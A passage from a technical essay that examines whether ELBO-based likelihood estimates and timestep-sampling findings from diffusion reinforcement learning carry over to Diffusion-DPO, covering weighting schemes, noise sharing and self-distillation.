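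The weighting results also complicate the conclusion. Choi and colleagues tested three weights on the velocity error, each with the estimate taken from one timestep and from all of them. Both versions with $(1-t)/t$, the weight the ELBO prescribes, were unstable. The constant weight worked in both versions, as did an adaptive weight that multiplies the squared error by $t$ and divides it by the size of the error. The adaptive weight, which the main experiments use, favors high noise, whereas the ELBO's weight favors low noise. The successful versions used a denoising error with a convenient weight, so the study gives little support to the ELBO as an estimate of log-probability.

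An error-based estimate does not guarantee success either. AWM, an earlier method that uses one with a constant weight, scored 0.89 on GenEval in the study's comparison, below Flow-GRPO's 0.95.

### From fresh samples to fixed pairs

Even if the reinforcement learning results are right, the ELBO may not be a reliable substitute for the likelihood in Diffusion-DPO, because its errors have less time to build up in reinforcement learning and are easier to detect there. Choi and colleagues generate new images in every round and compare the trained model with a recent copy of itself, so the margin error depends only on how much the gaps have changed since that copy. They also compute the reward from actual images, so if an update improves the denoising errors but not the images, this will show up in the next round's rewards. Diffusion-DPO compares the model with a fixed reference on fixed images,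 most of which came from other generators, and its loss doesn't depend on what the model now produces.

Because of this difference, the finding that one timestep works as well as all of them also may not fully apply to Diffusion-DPO. In that experiment, each likelihood ratio uses a single noise level, but the algorithm still covers every noise level for each image before it updates the model. The ratios should also stay near 1 because the recent copy is similar to the trained model. Near 1, the exponential is almost linear, so averaging inside or outside it makes little difference. Diffusion-DPO uses only one random timestep per pair at each update, and its margins grow large enough to saturate the sigmoid.

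The results on sampling error apply more directly to Diffusion-DPO. In *LLaDA 1.5*, sharing noise between the trained and the reference model was by far the most effective way to reduce the margin variance, and Diffusion-DPO already does this. The language results suggest that averaging several draws inside the log-sigmoid would also help, and that the draws should come from different noise levels.

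The argument against pushing down a lower bound applies to every rejected image in Diffusion-DPO. SPG's remedy does not transfer, because the formula for $U_k$ relies on each token changing exactly once, from hidden to visible, and Gaussian noise changes every number at every step. Self-distillation would be easier to adapt. During Diffusion-DPO training, one could generate images with the current model and add the ordinary denoising loss on them. Adding that loss on preferred images instead would pull the model toward the dataset. *DiPOD* tests self-distillation on language models and robot control, so its effect on an image model with fixed preference pairs is unknown.
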